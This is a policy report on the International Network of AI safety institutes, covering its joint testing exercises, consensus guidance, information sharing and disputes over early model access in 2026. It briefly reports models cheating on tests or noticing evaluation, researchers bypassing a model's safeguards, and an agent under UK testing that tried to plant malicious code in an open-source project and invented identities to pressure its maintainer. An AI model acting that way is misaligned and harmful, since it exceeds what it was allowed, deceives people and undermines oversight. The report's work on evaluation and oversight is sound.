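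Repeated attempts mattered much more. On about half of the easier problems, each model succeeded on some tries and failed on others, so an evaluator who allowed only one try could easily overestimate or underestimate the model's ability to solve them. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts but barely shrank over the next five, so five would have been enough for these models. Singapore's strand used only one run for each model and language, which is a further reason to treat its comparisons with caution.

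The evaluators caused some of the failures. A search of the transcripts found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. In one problem, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions gave the wrong name for a file. In another, both agents failed every time, apparently because they could not download a file that a person could open in an ordinary browser. Better agents might have got around these obstacles, but the scores probably understate what the two models could do.

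The report on the exercise contains a mistake. According to its detailed results, higher temperatures made Model E worse and barely affected Model F. The summary of key findings reverses the two models, and so does UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account for the public. The detailed results are more believable because two separate analyses of the data support them. The recommendation to check the settings for each model is the same in either case. But the report lists more than 60 contributors from nine members and the error still got through, which suggests that splitting up the analysis does not guarantee that anybody checks the whole.

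### Who led, who ran the models and who annotated

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) went through the reports on all three exercises and recorded what each member had done. This produced 29 records, one for each of the ten members in each exercise, except that the United States did not take part in the third. Three researchers coded each institute's role separately and resolved disagreements by discussion. The lead author had also co-written one of the 2024 proposals for organising the Network. The table shows the main roles the researchers found.

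| Member | Pilot | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Gave advice | Absent |
| Japan | Not recorded | Led, ran models | Translated tasks, labelled results |
| Australia | Not recorded | Ran models | Ran models |
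| France | Not recorded | Supplied a test, labelled answers | Wrote tasks, ran models |
| Republic of Korea | Not recorded | Translated prompts, labelled answers | Ran models |
| European Union | Not recorded | Gave advice | Ran models |
| Canada | Not recorded | Translated prompts, labelled answers | Translated tasks, labelled results |
| Kenya | Not recorded | Labelled answers | Wrote tasks, labelled results |

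In every exercise, the lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Among the other institutes, Australia ran models in the second and third exercises, and France, Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the third.

Kenya's part grew between the two later exercises. In the first, its staff labelled and analysed the Swahili answers. In the second, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. France was the only other member outside the leadership to contribute tasks. The Kenyan tasks entered the shared set, and other members translated and adapted them. For the Hindi version, Singapore replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks, using its own software and scoring rules, and there is no record that Kenya ran a model in any exercise.

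There is also no record of Canada running models, though it translated prompts, labelled answers, wrote the analyses of Cantonese and Farsi, and helped study the transcripts of the cybersecurity tests. Canada is rich and its institute is well funded, so a lack of money cannot be the whole reason some members did not run models. Adan and colleagues argue that the way the members organised the exercises partly explains it.

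Adan and her colleagues also admit that documents cannot show whether an institute chose its role or had to accept it. Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have agreed to specialise in languages. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than other members', so a member with no recorded role may still have contributed. This uncertainty applies to all seven pilot members outside the leadership, who are thanked in the report only for their "input". Government accounts also differ. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan among the leaders of the agent exercise, while the joint report lists only Singapore and the United Kingdom. Adan and her colleagues plan to interview participants, which could settle some of these questions.

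### What the roles suggest about who pays

Britain and Singapore both helped to lead all three joint tests, and Singapore did most of the work in the multilingual one. Britain has by far the largest budget, but Singapore's is much smaller. If budgets are a fair measure of what members have at stake, this counts against the prediction that those with the most at stake lead. Singapore did benefit, because each exercise made its testing software better known and gave other institutes practice with it or with its results. The reports don't show whether that was worth what Singapore put in.

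The American withdrawal offers a rough test of free-riding. The United States was one of three leaders in the pilot, gave only some advice on cybersecurity in the second exercise and was absent from the third. Other members did more as American involvement fell. France, Korea and the EU AI Office ran models for the first time, and the third exercise was the largest so far. The theory of free-riding predicts this, whereas members who contributed only because the Americans did should have done less. However, several of these institutes were new and still growing, so they might have done more in any case.

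The United States also continued to contribute indirectly. For the harder set of cybersecurity problems, the British-led teams used software that US CAISI had published.

### Should every member run the tests?

Results are easier to compare when one institute runs every test. In the pilot, three capable teams ran the same arithmetic test and at first got scores more than five points apart for reasons unrelated to the model. Singapore avoided this in the multilingual exercise by running all ten languages itself. But if Singapore had made another mistake in its set-up, it would have affected all ten languages, and there would have been few other results to compare them with. Japan and Australia provided a partial check by running the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently. A network could do this routinely, with modest extra work, by having a second institute repeat a sample of each test.

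Adan and colleagues are more concerned with what happens after an exercise ends. An institute that has only written tasks and labelled answers may be unable to repeat the test when a company releases a new model. They propose five conditions for future exercises:

- Each participant leads at least one type of harm or family of tasks, and decides how to measure and score it.
- Each participant gets computing power and access to the models directly, and not only through the leader.
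- The terms of that access are in writing and last for several years.
- The tasks reflect risks in the participants' own countries, and somebody checks the judge models in every language.
- Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped to make.

By these standards, Kenya's position in the agent exercise was mixed. It added risks that mattered at home, and its staff are named as authors. But it did not set the scoring rules, and there is no public evidence that it has lasting access to models or computing.

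The last condition is the easiest to meet, and the members have already partly met it. They published the multilingual datasets and the software for running them, so Kenya could repeat that test if it had the computers and staff. Direct access to computing would cost more, though not much for models of the size used in these exercises. The first condition is the hardest to meet. If nine members each led a strand with its own scoring, the exercise would need many more staff, and the results would be harder to compare. Rotating the leadership of a few strands, so that each member led one every few years, would probably work better.

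Adan and her colleagues also note that the judge models in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, the languages of people with little control over the tests. They do not claim that the lack of control caused the errors, and other results make this unlikely. Singapore, which had the most control, did the Hindi analysis itself. In the multilingual exercise, the judge model did worst in Japanese, although Japan was one of the leaders. The errors seem more likely to come from a shortage of training data in some languages and a lack of good instructions for the judge. Whatever the cause, they are right to suggest checking the judge model against native speakers in each language.

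### Smaller tests since July 2025

Adan and her colleagues searched until October 2026 and found no later exercise by the whole Network. The members have put more of their joint effort into written guidance. Two of them, Korea and Singapore, have continued to test agents together. In January 2026 they announced that they had finished a joint exercise on data leaks. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the exercise, and the full report followed in June.

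The two institutes gave agents 12 routine jobs, such as handling the paperwork for a new employee, and looked for five types of leak (Singapore AISI, 2026). For instance, an agent might fail to recognise a password as sensitive, or send internal information to somebody outside the company. The institutes first agreed on the agent's main features, and they chose tasks closer to real work than the earlier ones. Both changes address weaknesses that the members had found in July 2025.

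## What the networks have agreed in published guidance and reports

Since the last joint test involving the whole Network, the members have published two texts together, a short statement in February 2026 and a guide to good practice in July.

### Eight agreements and five open questions

The February statement, which AISI published, came out of the San Diego meeting and contains eight points of agreement. Three concern the design of a test. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, and consider whether the results would differ in other languages and cultures. Two concern the reliability of the results. Evaluators should check for faults even when money is short, for instance by reading transcripts, and they should report uncertainty and make the test resemble real use. The remaining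 three concern reporting. Evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, and state the main findings in terms that policymakers can follow.

The American account of the statement was more cautious than the British one. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described the consensus as preliminary and limited it to automated evaluations, in which software or a judge model scores the answers. It also said that US CAISI takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The other members may not share those aims, but they can still agree with US CAISI on how to report a test.

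The members left five questions open, including whether every evaluation needs a risk model. If an AI model scored 90 per cent on a virology exam, for example, evaluators using a risk model would have to explain how that knowledge could help somebody make a weapon and what obstacles would remain. That explanation would make the score more useful to a government worried about weapons. But many evaluators use public benchmarks only to compare AI models, and requiring a risk model would slow them down for little benefit.

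The members also could not settle what evaluators should do first when they cannot do everything. A hospital choosing a chatbot and a security agency worried about cyberattacks would reasonably have different priorities. Members were also unable to agree on how much evaluators should publish, because a full account of how a tester broke a model's safeguards lets others check the result but also shows them how to break the safeguards. For report templates, they faced a choice between a fixed form, which makes results easy to compare but suits some tests badly, and a loose one, which suits more tests but makes results harder to compare.

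The last question was how to test whole AI systems. The members agreed that evaluators should do this but had no settled method. A bank's chatbot, for example, combines a model with filters, instructions and access to accounts. Another bank may build a quite different system around the same model, so a test of one chatbot reveals little about the other. More research could improve these tests, but the other four questions depend largely on what an evaluation is for, and the members may never find a single answer to them.

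### The guide for outside evaluators

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is written for third-party evaluators, especially new ones that use existing benchmarks and score the answers automatically. It covers the steps of an evaluation in the order they are carried out.

Evaluators first decide why they are testing, then define what they will measure and what they will leave out. They then look for a public benchmark that fits. They should read some of the questions, check that they are neither too easy nor too hard to show differences between models, and consider whether a model may have seen the answers in training. They also have to decide whether software can score the answers well enough. The members warn that automation can lead evaluators to test what software can easily score rather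 than what they set out to measure.

When evaluators compare models, they should always score the answers in the same way. How they obtain the answers depends on their purpose. Giving every model the same instructions makes comparison simple, but a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Evaluators who want to find out how much each model can do therefore have to adapt the prompt to each one.

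Evaluators who adjust a prompt until the score rises may end up with one that works only on those questions. The members therefore recommend dividing a benchmark into three sets: two to five questions for exploring by hand, about 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and about 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the final set while tuning. This is sound advice, but it makes the final score less precise, which matters most with a small benchmark. If 50 of 200 questions remain for the final score, a result of 80 per cent is uncertain by about 11 points either way, compared with less than 6 points for all 200. The members allow for this by treating the percentages as a rule of thumb.

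Evaluators should also record settings that many readers would not expect to matter. Two cloud companies can offer nominally the same model with different abilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero because of how a provider batches requests.

Evaluators should try a small run before a full one and compare the results with published scores, since a large gap suggests a fault. They should keep complete logs of the model's answers and the judge model's verdicts, and check a sample of those verdicts against human ones. In the logs, they may find that the model cheated, perhaps by looking up the answers online, or that it remarked that it was being tested, though a model may recognise a test without saying so.

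### How two evaluators can get different scores

Suppose two evaluators run the same model on the same 200 questions. The model always answers 80 correctly, answers another 60 correctly about half the time, and never solves the remaining 60. One evaluator allows one attempt per question and reports about 55 per cent. The other allows five attempts and counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. Nearly all of the 60 uncertain questions now count, so this evaluator reports about 69 per cent.

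Careless tuning can also make the evaluators' scores differ. If the second evaluator allowed only one attempt, but tried 20 wordings of the prompt on all 200 questions and reported the best result, luck would raise the score by four points, to about 59 per cent, even if no wording was really better than another.

Under the guide, both evaluators would state how many attempts they allowed and how they combined them. The scores would still be 55 and 69, but a reader could see why they differed. Keeping separate questions for the final score would remove the four points that came from luck.

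### What the members borrowed and what they left out

The guide builds on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The members still cited the draft in July. They took three design principles from it (comparability, realism and control of costs) and refer readers to it throughout for details. Their main addition is advice on elicitation for third-party evaluators, much of it with links to British work. Only the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and the European Union have publications of their own among the 27 works in the guide's bibliography. The other six members may have shaped the text in meetings, but it does not identify their contributions.

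The International Network's guide leaves out a large part of the field, including how to build a new evaluation and interpret the results. It also omits tests of safeguards, tests of agents, assessments by specialists, tests of how a model tends to behave, and uplift studies, which measure whether AI makes people better at a task. These tests and studies matter more than benchmarks for some of the dangers that led governments to found institutes. For example, a high score on a chemistry quiz is weaker evidence of danger than a study in which novices use AI to complete laboratory work they could not complete without it.

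American officials have since started to address one of these gaps. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about uplift studies. US CAISI had changed its name again by then, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

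The guide has no instructions on testing in several languages. This omission is more surprising, because languages and cultures were among the eight points in February and the members had learned a good deal about translation and native speakers from two joint exercises. The instructions also omit preregistration, in which researchers fix their plans before they collect data, although the members call it best practice in the glossary.

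### Answers from individual institutes

Several members have published their own answers to the February questions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators share information by default but withhold dangerous details and a large proportion of their test questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends testing a product as its users would use it, with the same filters, tools and memory. For example, a general model might invent a historical fact, while a shop's chatbot might invent a refund policy. According to AISI, the French institute advises evaluators to start from the decision their results will inform and to run cheap tests before expensive ones.

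The Canadian AI Safety Institute also refers to a fourth paper, by the EU AI Office, on the opportunities or risks a test addresses. Only the question about templates has no paper of its own. The Canadian institute considers templates useful but thinks they should stay flexible, because rigid ones encourage people to game them.

### Reports by independent experts

The International AI Safety Report uses a different process for reaching agreement. The British government commissioned it after the Bletchley summit and pays for its secretariat, which the British institute hosts. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and independent researchers write it. An advisory panel nominated by governments comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to publish. In the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence*, the two governments said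 they expected their institutes to advance future reports together.

Because no government has a veto, the writers can include a finding that one of them dislikes, and they can describe a disagreement among experts without having to resolve it. The Network's members, by contrast, publish as agreed only what all ten accept. However, a government that nominates an adviser to the report has not endorsed its conclusions. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments approve summaries line by line, which is slow but makes the findings harder for them to disown later.

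The second edition, published in February 2026, focused more than the first on emerging risks from the most capable models and described several ways AI might develop by 2030. The writers had also begun publishing short updates between editions, because a yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly.

The United Nations now has a panel as well. NYU CIC's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, together with a political forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026 and has started publishing thematic briefs. It has to present its findings at every Dialogue, so it is guaranteed an audience that includes China and many countries without an institute. After the first Dialogue, though, the chairs noted that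 views still differed on the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

If the two panels reach the same conclusion independently, a government that distrusts one of them may believe the other.

### Who uses these texts

Five months after the members finished the guide, there is little public evidence that anyone outside the Network follows it. The Canadian institute cites it, but as a member it helped to agree the text. The guide mentions that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but the EU published that code a year earlier, so the requirement did not come from the guide. The guide also draws on the work of outside evaluators, such as a protocol for testing agents from METR, a non-profit.

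The EU may yet use the guide. Under the code, companies can use external evaluations to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission has been working with experts on independence and qualification requirements for the evaluators. If those requirements cited the guide, evaluators who wanted the work would have a commercial reason to follow it. Formal standards offer another route. AISI hopes the best practice it is developing with industry will later inform them, though it does not want to impose requirements on developers itself.

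Outside evaluators have recently been pressing for independence from the companies they assess. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to frontier AI companies. They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and receive no payment that depends on their findings. The Network's guide covers how to run a test well but none of these conditions, so an evaluator could follow every instruction in it and still be too close to the company.

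The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of research priorities, built on the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. This is evidence that the report has influenced researchers outside government, which is easier to trace than influence on ministers.

One way to measure the guide's effect would be to count how many evaluators' reports include the number of attempts, the provider and the uncertainty before and after July 2026. NIST's draft could also cause a rise, but no change would suggest that few people had acted on either document.

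### Are the agreements too obvious?

Any student of experimental science would recognize much of the advice, such as knowing what you are measuring, keeping records and reporting uncertainty. A critic could fairly ask why ten governments took 20 months from the Network's launch to produce the guide.

One answer is that evaluators often neglect these basics. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a report by the British institute on tests of whether models secretly do things people do not want. The institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. The institutes themselves learned only from the pilot test how much small differences in procedure could change a score.

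Simple rules, such as reporting a confidence interval, can also change how a result should be read. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model with 83 correct answers out of 100. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better. Better statistical methods can sometimes narrow such ranges. NIST tested a more elaborate method on the scores of 22 leading models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

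Comparable measurement needs agreed basics, but the guide supplies only some of them. The members often ask evaluators to consider a matter or to document and justify a choice, so two laboratories can follow the guide and still publish scores that are not directly comparable. They don't say which steps an evaluator with little money should put first, though they point to a paper on how much testing is enough. Officials from the EU AI Office helped to write that paper, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). The guide also excludes tests of how models tend to behave, a category that includes much of the work the British institute had criticised.

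A single page of compulsory items might do more good. It could require every report to state the model version, the provider, the prompt, the number of attempts and the confidence interval. It would omit most of the guide's advice, but anyone could check in a few minutes whether an evaluator had complied. It would also force the members to decide how much of a report template should be fixed.

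## What official records show about mandates, secrecy and access to models

Two institutes that follow the same testing guide may still struggle to work together because their governments have given them different jobs or forbid them to share findings, or because only one of them has access to a model. Official statements from 2026 show all of these obstacles, most clearly in a dispute between the United States and one of its closest allies.

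### What each government wants from its institute

Britain, like the United States, dropped "safety" from its institute's name in 2025. The British government wanted the renamed AI Security Institute to focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The American change went further. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave US CAISI the task of writing security guidelines for AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards. Wählisch says the new mission gives more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. In February 2026, NIST said US CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the International Network, as well as for rigorous measurement.

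Members with different aims can agree on methods, but they are less likely to agree on whether the Network should publicly report a serious fault in an American company's newest model.

The EU AI Office is a regulator that can penalise companies, so a company may be less frank with a research institute that passes its findings to the Office. The Office also needs evidence that would survive a legal challenge, whereas a research institute can publish a preliminary result and correct it later.

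The Canadian and Australian institutes also study dangers closer to everyday life, and Kenya plans a broader role for its institute than testing the most capable models.

Unequal budgets widen these differences. A joint test that cost each participant $1 million in staff time and computing would take about 1.5 per cent of the British institute's budget, as CSIS estimated it in 2024, and 10 per cent of a typical institute's. A small institute therefore has to be much surer that the test serves its own government's purposes. Staff numbers would be a poor basis for comparison, because the French institute draws on four older bodies and many of the EU AI Office's staff enforce or explain the AI Act.

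Taken together, the mandates suit some joint projects much better than others.

| Joint project | Members it suits | What holds the others back |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms, statistics and report formats | All ten | Very little, though a member with its own format may not want to change it |
| Tests of released models in many languages | All ten | Staff time and computing |
| Tests of fraud and data leaks by AI agents | Most | Lower priority for an institute that concentrates on national security |
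| Tests of unreleased models | Members that have a company's consent | Companies' caution and, since 2026, American policy |
| Tests related to weapons | A few close allies | Secrecy rules |
| Evidence for enforcing the AI Act | The EU AI Office | No duty to enforce it, though they can supply methods |

The Network has mostly done the kinds of work listed in the top three rows. Its narrow focus on evaluation may therefore be due as much to the small overlap between members' mandates as to a lack of ambition.

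Mandates can also change during a project. Wählisch warns that a new government can redirect an institute's research priorities and its relations with companies, and recommends stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. A network cannot give its members either, but it can choose projects short enough to finish under one government, and publish data and software as it goes so others can continue if one member leaves.

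### What members can tell one another

An institute that wants to help its partners must still decide what it can safely share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide this. It focused on those two because they were in countries with leading AI companies and had information that the other members lacked.

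She started from information that would benefit the Network by building trust, helping members agree or saving them work. For each kind, an institute should ask whether the information might include a company's secrets or other sensitive material, and whether a leak could help somebody build more capable AI or endanger national security, for instance by misusing a model.

If the answer to both questions is no, the institute should share the information by default. Thurnherr called these cases "no brainers". If either answer is a clear yes, the information is "high trust", and the institute should keep it from the Network for now, though it might share it with a single ally. Everything else is a "gray area", where the institute decides case by case according to its country's priorities.

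Inspect, the British institute's software for running evaluations, is an obvious thing to share because it contains no company's secrets and gives an attacker little help. Thurnherr put definitions of an AI incident and lessons about how to expand an institute in the same category.

A detailed method for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities falls in the gray area because it would help criminals as well as other institutes. Forecasts of future models' abilities also fall in the gray area because a malicious group might learn from them which model is worth stealing.

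Thurnherr classes the results of a test on an unreleased model as high trust, since competitors could learn from a leak what a company is about to launch. Once the model is on sale, Thurnherr moves the same results to the gray area. Some secrets therefore become much less sensitive on a known date. Members of the Network could agree, for example, to review each set of results a month after the model's release, so that partners would not have to keep asking for them.

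She is cautious partly because a leak becomes more likely as more institutes hold a document. If each holder has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 4 per cent with two holders and about 18 per cent with ten.

However, keeping secrets from other institutes is less useful if someone can steal them from the company. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, told the *Guardian* in October 2026 that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

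Thurnherr also worried about keeping companies' trust. A company that cooperates voluntarily can stop if an institute passes on too much. That institute would then lose its access, while the other nine members would benefit from what it shared. Institutes therefore have a reason to share too little, even when everyone agrees that sharing would make people safer.

She recognised that her categories were broad and would need to be divided. She also left some drawbacks of sharing out of her two questions, including the staff time it takes and the danger of a research "monoculture" in which everyone uses the same methods. This danger is greatest for the information she thought easiest to share, such as software and standards.

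In the gray area, if an institute decides each case by its own country's priorities, its partners also can't predict what they will receive. Publishing its criteria in advance, even strict ones, would be more useful to them.

The Canadian institute advises sharing by default, with exceptions, and an evaluator can apply this advice to each part of a report instead of classifying the whole. Suppose a test finds that a model helps with cyberattacks when a user asks in a certain way. The evaluator could publish how often this happened and the uncertainty in that estimate, describe the general method to the Network, and give the exact prompts only to the company and one trusted partner. The public version would be harder to check, but it would be better than publishing nothing.

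*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) covers the harder case of cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China. It examines whether joint research on a topic could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. The most promising topics it identifies are shared protocols and technical ways to verify that parties are keeping an agreement about AI.

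Rivals each have a reason to help design verification methods, even though verification sounds like the most contentious subject, because neither would rely on a method the other had designed alone. Shared protocols are close to what the Network already produces. If such protocols are safe enough for rivals to discuss, the Network has little reason to keep its own guidance secret, and it has published that guidance.

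### How Britain lost and regained early access

The Network's members can test any publicly released model, but only some institutes get access before release. The Network's pilot and cybersecurity tests required no permission because they used openly available models, though governments were more worried about other models.

Wählisch thinks that depending on companies' consent weakens the British institute, because a company that it criticises too strongly might refuse to cooperate next time. Companies can also mention government testing in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found. The British government discloses little about this testing either. When a member of parliament asked which companies had given the institute early access, a minister replied in January 2026 that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested, according to the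 Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Later that year it turned out that a company's consent was not enough.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it meant for testers outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. | The British institute had already tested them. |
| 12 June | The US government applied export controls to both models. | No foreign national could use them. |
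| 26 June | The US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. | Foreign employees of the listed organisations could use it too. |
| 30 June and 1 July | The government lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5. | Fable 5 returned worldwide. Anthropic was still negotiating wider foreign access to Mythos 5. |
| Early September | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. | The British institute did not get to test it first. |
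| 24 September | Politico reported that the White House wanted to test new models before Britain did. | OpenAI and Anthropic were to hold back their models until then. |
| 11 October | The *Telegraph* reported that the White House had changed its mind. | Companies could again give the British institute early access. |

The June order took effect immediately and applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company turned off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

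The American government restricted Fable 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around the model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic also reported that US CAISI, the government's own testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

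What happened to the foreign institutes' access is less certain. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the UK institute had been one of only a few organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not say then that it still had access. The order covered every foreign national, and Anthropic mentioned no exception for government testers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) or its later account. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order also covered people in partner countries who used the models to defend computer systems. So the foreign institutes very probably lost access for almost three weeks, unless they had a private arrangement.

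Britain asked for an exemption. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026), citing the *Telegraph*, reports that a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one. The partial relief of 26 June applied to listed organisations. Lutnick's letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, removed the licence requirement for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. A Canadian working for a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5, but a Canadian government scientist might not be able to.

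Access had been uncertain even before June. According to a press account included in *Lawmakers demand answers*, from the Office of Representative Liccardo, Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. American officials became concerned and considered export controls, but held off after Anthropic withdrew the company's access. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. These cases show that the government could influence who used a model without issuing a formal order.

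In a written answer to parliament, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, said it expected export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access to the most advanced AI. It planned to use several providers and make the most of the models it could get, which it thought were good enough for most research. This is probably true of research on fraud or translation, but less true of research on the newest dangers, which appear first in models that few people can use.

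After the June dispute, Anthropic promised, as part of its collaboration with the US government, to give "designated government partners" more early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help with the tests. The dispute therefore seems to have widened the gap in access between American testers and those elsewhere.

### The September request

Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic released without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. In the same week, the institute tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rated as having "critical" cybersecurity ability. The danger of the models alone can hardly explain why the institute could test Astra but not Mythos 5.1.

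The White House's request became public three weeks later. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official had confirmed it. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before other countries received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released on 22 September.

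The American reason is serious, because whoever first has a model that can find software flaws can repair their own systems before others learn how to attack them. But Britain wants early access for the same reason, and its banks and hospitals use much of the same software. The description of the policy also fits the record poorly, since the American government's testing of Fable 5 before its June launch did not stop the British institute from testing it before launch too.

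When governments take turns testing a model, the later ones can be shut out if the company does not delay its release. Suppose a company allows four weeks for outside tests and the Americans go first. If they take three weeks, the British have one left, and if they take all four, the British can test the model only after its release, when criminals can use it too. Adding more governments to the queue makes the problem worse. Testing in parallel would avoid this, but the first government would have to trust the others with the model.

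The request also resembles half of the Bletchley plan, under which each government would arrange domestic testing and share the results. The White House wanted to test domestically, but nothing in the reports suggests that it offered to share the results with Britain.

The reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to Butcher. It would restore access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House does not seem to have announced it. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) is a Reuters report based on the *Telegraph*'s reporting, and neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had responded to Reuters. Research that takes a year to plan is hard to base on access that officials can withdraw and restore in private.

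The British institute had meanwhile given its partners a reason for caution. In July, agents it was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet, as Wählisch recounts. One tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. The institute found and disclosed the incident itself, and set out to change its practices. There is no sign that the incident influenced the White House, but it shows that good intentions are not enough to make an institute a safe place to test models. A government that shares a dangerous model needs to know how its partner will contain it. The Network could usefully develop common rules for this, and all ten members could help to write them, whether or not they can test unreleased models.

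### Arrangements between close allies

Two governments that trust each other can avoid some of these difficulties by working outside the Network. The British and American institutes did so in late 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. According to Anthropic, both governments also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in 2026, as part of thousands of hours of testing before its launch.

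Such tests let two institutes check each other's work on the most important models, which the Network's own exercises have not done. But cooperation between testers does not bind the officials who control exports. In the summer of 2026, Britain had no say in the American decision to restrict Fable 5 and got no exemption afterwards, although it had helped to test the model.

Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October, two days after the news of the American reversal. The renewal may not have been a response to that news, since the partnership dates from 2024 and governments usually take longer than two days to negotiate a text. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) confirms that sensitive reports will go through Five Eyes channels.

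These channels already exist. Intelligence services in the five countries have long-standing rules about who may read a secret document and how to store it, so the institutes do not have to invent any. The alliance has also worked on AI before, when its members jointly urged organisations in June 2026 to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI. If an institute finds, for example, a reliable way to make a model help with a weapon, telling one partner through a secure channel is much better than telling no one.

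However, the partnership cannot solve the problem of access. Britain and Canada can share their findings about an American model, but not the model itself if the United States objects. The June order made no exception for members of the Five Eyes.

The arrangement also disadvantages Network members outside the alliance. If the British institute learns that a model can break into banking software common in Korea and Singapore, Canada may hear the details through the secure channel, while the two countries most at risk get them later or not at all. New Zealand could also receive them, although it does not belong to the Network.

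A network can reserve some benefits for members that contribute, but access to the Five Eyes channels depends on belonging to the alliance. Singapore helped to lead all three joint tests but is not in the alliance, so it cannot gain access by contributing more. If the most valuable findings go through these channels, the six of the Network's ten members that are excluded have less reason to put staff into its work.

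Britain and Canada could reduce this problem by writing two reports on each sensitive finding. The full report would go through the secure channel, and a shorter one, without the details an attacker needs, would go to the whole Network by a fixed date. Thurnherr suggested something similar for reports of cyberattacks on AI companies. A warning that a certain kind of software is at risk would let Korea and Singapore start protecting it, even if the warning left out the method of attack.

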